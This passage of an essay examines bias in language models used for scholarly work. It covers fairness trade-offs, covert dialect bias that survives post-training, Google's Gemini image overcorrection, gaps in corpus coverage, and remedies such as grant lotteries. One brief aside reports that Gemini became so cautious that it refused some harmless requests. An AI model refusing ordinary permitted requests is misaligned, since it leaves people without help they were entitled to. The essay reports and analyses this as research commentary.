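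$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

- $p$ is the share of a group's papers that are sound.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended papers that are sound.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of sound papers that the model turns down.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsound papers that it recommends.

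Suppose two groups of authors submit 1,000 papers each, and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both.

| | Group A ($p$ = 0.5) | Group B ($p$ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers recommended | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unsound papers recommended | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of recommendations that are sound | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An editor can trust a recommendation equally for both groups, and a sound paper is equally likely to be recommended in each. But an unsound paper is four times as likely to be recommended if it comes from group A. A developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keep its recommendations 80% reliable, but the formula then requires a false-negative rate of 0.8, so the model would have to reject 400 of the group's 500 sound papers instead of 100. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal shares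 of sound papers or the model makes no mistakes.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, think the problem is even worse for general-purpose language models. Fairness definitions like these assume a known task and a known population. A chatbot might review a paper for one user and plan a holiday for the next, and nobody could check every combination of task, user and group. Anthis and colleagues examined several standard fairness frameworks and concluded that each either doesn't logically extend to such a model or isn't feasible. They recommend testing models in particular contexts instead.

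Chouldechova's result is a good reason to distrust anyone who certifies a chatbot as fair in general, but it matters much less to a journal. A journal has one task and a fairly clear target: the same manuscript should get the same score whoever wrote it. The result does not justify giving a manuscript a lower score because its author has an address in Lagos.

Where definitions of fairness do conflict, coming close to satisfying all of them may be good enough. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found many models that satisfied supposedly incompatible definitions at once if small differences between groups were allowed. This is harder when the groups differ as much as the two in the table. Allowing small differences also doesn't help with reading lists, where the four measures of representation require different numbers of scholars and somebody has to choose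 which measure to use.

### Groups and settings that nobody tests

Developers can correct a bias only if they look for it. According to Zajko, InstructGPT's raters filled in a form covering ten protected classes, including race, sex, age and disability. Efforts to correct bias mostly omit economic class and divisions specific to countries in the Global South, such as, perhaps, caste in India. Zajko notes that people in capitalist societies generally accept discrimination by class. Discrimination by academic prestige is similarly accepted. Universities advertise their rankings, so a model that defers to those rankings is unlikely to cause a scandal that gets a company's attention.

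Testing one trait at a time can also miss the people who are worst off. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, a gap that separate averages for women and for dark skin would have understated. An auditor covering every combination of 50 countries, two genders, three career stages and five levels of university would have to test 1,500 groups.

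The setting of a test can be just as misleading. In their four case studies, Zollo and colleagues showed that a model could perform equally well for every group and still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Similarly, a research tool might summarise everyone's papers accurately but describe some groups' findings more tentatively. Results in the case studies also depended on how testers tried to provoke bad answers, whether they asked one question or held a conversation, and sampling settings that users can change.

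Software can do some of this searching. For *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might sway another model's decisions, then varied those features and measured the effect. In hiring, lending and university admissions, they found known biases about gender and race, as well as some that nobody had listed beforehand. These included reactions to an applicant's English proficiency and to how formal the writing was, both of which matter a good deal in scholarship. But the suggestions still come from a language model, which may miss some biases itself. Some corrections don't need a list of groups. Deleting every name and affiliation protects a discipline's outsiders even if nobody has worked out who they are, although the text may still reveal who they are.

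### Hiding a bias without removing it

A correction can change what a model writes about a group without changing how it treats the group's members. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like.

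Post-training with human feedback made language models' overt stereotypes about African Americans more favorable but left their covert stereotypes roughly unchanged. GPT-4 gave mostly flattering adjectives when asked about African Americans by name, but associated writers with much worse traits when the only cue was their use of African American English. Models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical criminal trials (68.7% against 62.1%).

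A model could similarly praise Nigerian universities but give lower scores to manuscripts written in Nigerian English. This possibility would need to be tested separately, because a research paper contains far more information about its author's abilities than a tweet does.

*Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), by Bai, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar split in eight models that avoided openly prejudiced statements. The team adapted a psychological test that measures how readily people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words, then asked the models to make decisions about people. For example, the models tended to suggest science for men and humanities for women. The word associations predicted choices between two people better than judgements about one person, which is relevant to editors because they often have to choose between manuscripts.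 The models that AlDahoul and colleagues tested likewise treated people differently only when they had to choose.

Edits like Karvonen and Marks's may also leave more bias in place than they appear to. By 2016, researchers could remove a gender direction from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in simpler language software. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words originally most associated with either men or women and grouped them by their edited numbers. The groups still matched the original male and female associations for 92.5% of the words. The edit had removed the direction researchers used to measure the bias, but most of the pattern remained.

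This criticism applies less to Karvonen and Marks because they measured whom the models chose to interview, and those choices became more equal. If a model makes the same decision regardless of the applicant's gender, traces of gender left in its internal representations don't harm her. Those traces could matter if someone used the model for a different task, so the model needs to be tested again for each new use.

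It would also be unfair to blame post-training for a bias it merely failed to remove. People who ask a chatbot about an ethnic group are better off if it doesn't insult the group, even if it is still biased against the group's dialect. The main danger is that a university may see a chatbot refuse every racist request and wrongly decide that no audit is needed.

### Corrections that overshoot

The best-known failed correction is Google's. Image generators tended to depict people in high-status jobs as white men, so Google tuned its chatbot Gemini to show a range of people when it added pictures of people in February 2024. The tuning also applied to historical figures, and Gemini produced Black Founding Fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained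 that the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

The pictures of Nazi soldiers were worse than an ordinary error. Zajko cites the legal scholars Jacobi and Sag, who objected that the images presented a movement based on racial purity as multiracial, and so erased its racism. A model writing the history of science could make a similar mistake. If it gave women an equal part in a nineteenth-century academy that didn't admit them, it would conceal the exclusion that Rossiter and others worked to document.

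OpenAI seems to have made the opposite mistake. The documentation for its image generator DALL-E 3 described a correction in which ChatGPT rewrote vague requests, adding a phrase such as "middle-aged Filipino man". It illustrated this with portraits of veterinarians who were all white before the correction and varied in race and age afterwards. In August 2024 Zajko requested the same portrait 40 times and got results like the uncorrected ones. The sample was small, and he couldn't establish whether OpenAI had weakened or dropped the correction. But he points out that Google was criticized more harshly for too much diversity than OpenAI was for too little, which gives companies a reason to leave a familiar bias uncorrected.

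Corrections to text can overshoot as well. The gaps Karvonen and Marks found before their edit consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Post-training against the opposite prejudice might have caused this, although they didn't test that explanation. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 questions about when it is right to treat groups differently. One concerned the American military draft, which by law applies only to men. Some methods of reducing bias made models worse at recognising such differences.

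However, Google's failure is weak evidence against corrections in general. The company applied one rule to requests that needed different treatment, and a capable model can distinguish a request for a surgeon from a request for a signatory of the Declaration of Independence. An overcorrection is also as easy to detect in an audit as the original bias, because it only reverses the sign of the gap. Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced the gaps even though they favored groups that have traditionally faced prejudice.

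### What a better model leaves alone

Even an even-handed model is limited by the literature it can access. Khanna, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating the Scope of Scholarly Publishing*, counted 25,671 journals that used Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. The journals published research in 60 languages, and about 80% of them were in the Global South. Web of Science, one of the main indexes of research, covered 1.2% of the journals, or roughly 300. A tool that searched only that index would miss the rest, even if it ranked results fairly.

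How much a correction to the model can achieve depends on where papers are lost. In the earlier example, 30% of the papers on a topic come from outside the West, but they make up only 18% of the papers a model can recall. This is because the corpus includes a smaller proportion of non-Western papers than of Western ones, and the model can recall a smaller proportion of those included.

| Correction | Non-Western share of the papers the model can recall |
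|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Equal recall, same corpus | 24% |
| Equal coverage, same recall | 23% |
| Both | 30% |

Equalising recall would recover about half of the lost share. The other half belongs to papers that aren't in the corpus, so retraining on the same texts can't recover it. The correction would therefore help, but it is insufficient by itself. People who say that technical fixes "don't work" often confuse being insufficient with being ineffective.

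Developers have less control over funding and career incentives. Leonhard Dobusch argues in *GenAI is not breaking academia. It highlights what was already broken* (governance across borders, 2026) that AI does most damage where academia was already in trouble. The European Research Council could fund only 8.8% of the 4,807 proposals for its 2026 Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers. The next call drew 7,710 applications, and the projected success rate fell to 4.8%. Dobusch thinks AI removed the effort that used to limit how many people applied. That is plausible, though the totals alone can't separate AI's effect from that of other causes, such as a shortage of money elsewhere.

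Removing every bias from the models that applicants use wouldn't create more grants or change how reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas. Dobusch cites a field experiment from about ten years ago in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. He also describes how the *Financial Times* revised its influential list of 50 business journals in April 2026, replacing *Organization Studies*, *Human Relations* and the *Journal of Business Ethics* with three journals based in the United States. A lecturer whose school counts publications in the listed journals has a strong reason to write for American journals, whatever a chatbot recommends.

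All of this is true, but the same objection applies to nearly any single reform. If universities abolished journal rankings, GPT-4o mini would still give slightly lower scores to papers from Bridgewater State, but nobody concludes from this that abolishing rankings would be pointless.

Institutions also play an important role in getting corrections made in the first place. In 2022, Meta agreed to change how its software chose the audience for housing advertisements in order to settle a lawsuit brought by the US Justice Department. The fix was entirely technical: a second algorithm that rebalances the audience to look more like the population eligible to see the advertisement.

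### Changes to corpora, rules and habits

Most critics want other changes alongside technical ones. Tali Otmani proposes that universities and publishers help add more research in languages other than English, qualitative studies and work on marginalised populations to training corpora. She doesn't test the idea, but parts of it look practical. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* that OpenAlex, an open index launched in 2022, covers languages far more evenly than Web of Science. They also checked 6,836 articles by hand and found that OpenAlex's language labels exaggerate the share of English, so an audit that relied on those labels would undercount research in other languages.

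Adding a paper to a corpus doesn't make a model recommend it, because famous papers still appear there far more often. Developers would probably have to change how they weight texts, which is another technical correction. Some communities also don't want to hand over their material. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected over 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition because it wanted Māori people to keep control of them.

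The evidence is better for involving the public in setting a model's aims. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow them. One principle was that answers should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. This model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested than one trained on the developer's own principles, and did equally well in language and mathematics.

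The test used multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a disabled researcher's manuscript. A vote among a cross-section of Americans also gives small groups little influence, so it isn't a substitute for the participatory research with disabled people that Tali Otmani has in mind. But the vote partly addresses Hacker and colleagues' worry about who chooses the target, because the public chose the principles that post-training put into the model.

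For funding, Dobusch favours choosing at least some grants by lottery. In the usual partial lottery, reviewers first decide which proposals are good enough, and a draw then decides which of those get money. This stops tiny differences in score from determining careers. Suppose 100 proposals are good enough but only 20 can be funded, and 30 of the 100 come from lesser-known universities. If a slight penalty pushes most of those 30 down the ranking, perhaps two get funded, whereas a draw would fund six on average.

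The Austrian Science Fund already uses a partial lottery in one programme, and the Australian Research Council will start another in 2027. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022 and reported a rise in applications and awards among scholars from ethnic minorities. The Academy had no comparison group, so other changes could explain some of the rise. A lottery does not help people whom biased reviewers exclude before the draw. People who use AI to submit more proposals would also have a better chance of winning, so a funder would need to limit applications per person.

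Journals could change their rules more easily. Tali Otmani cites Lin (2025), who says that journals require authors to declare AI use and then reject almost every submission that does. Otmani wants journals to judge how openly authors describe their use of AI, instead of counting any use against the paper. This should help second-language authors most, though nobody has yet shown that editors would follow such a rule.

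The rest of her advice is for researchers, who should ask models explicitly for under-represented perspectives, compare the answers with specialised collections, and map the literature with tools such as Connected Papers and ResearchRabbit. Prompts are a weak remedy, since asking models to ignore gender barely reduced their bias in Jiangen He's experiment. Comparing several models' lists to weed out invented papers also discards obscure ones. The mapping tools rely heavily on citation links, so they may also miss work that few people have cited. Specialised collections are probably the best of these checks. For example, a student of irrigation in the Sahel could search African Journals Online to see which papers the chatbot had left out.

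Cross-checking also requires people to resist advice they have already seen, which they do badly. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. When people had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too in up to 90% of cases, sometimes even when they thought the advice was poor. Researchers might therefore do better to search the literature before asking a chatbot, though the experiment didn't test that order.
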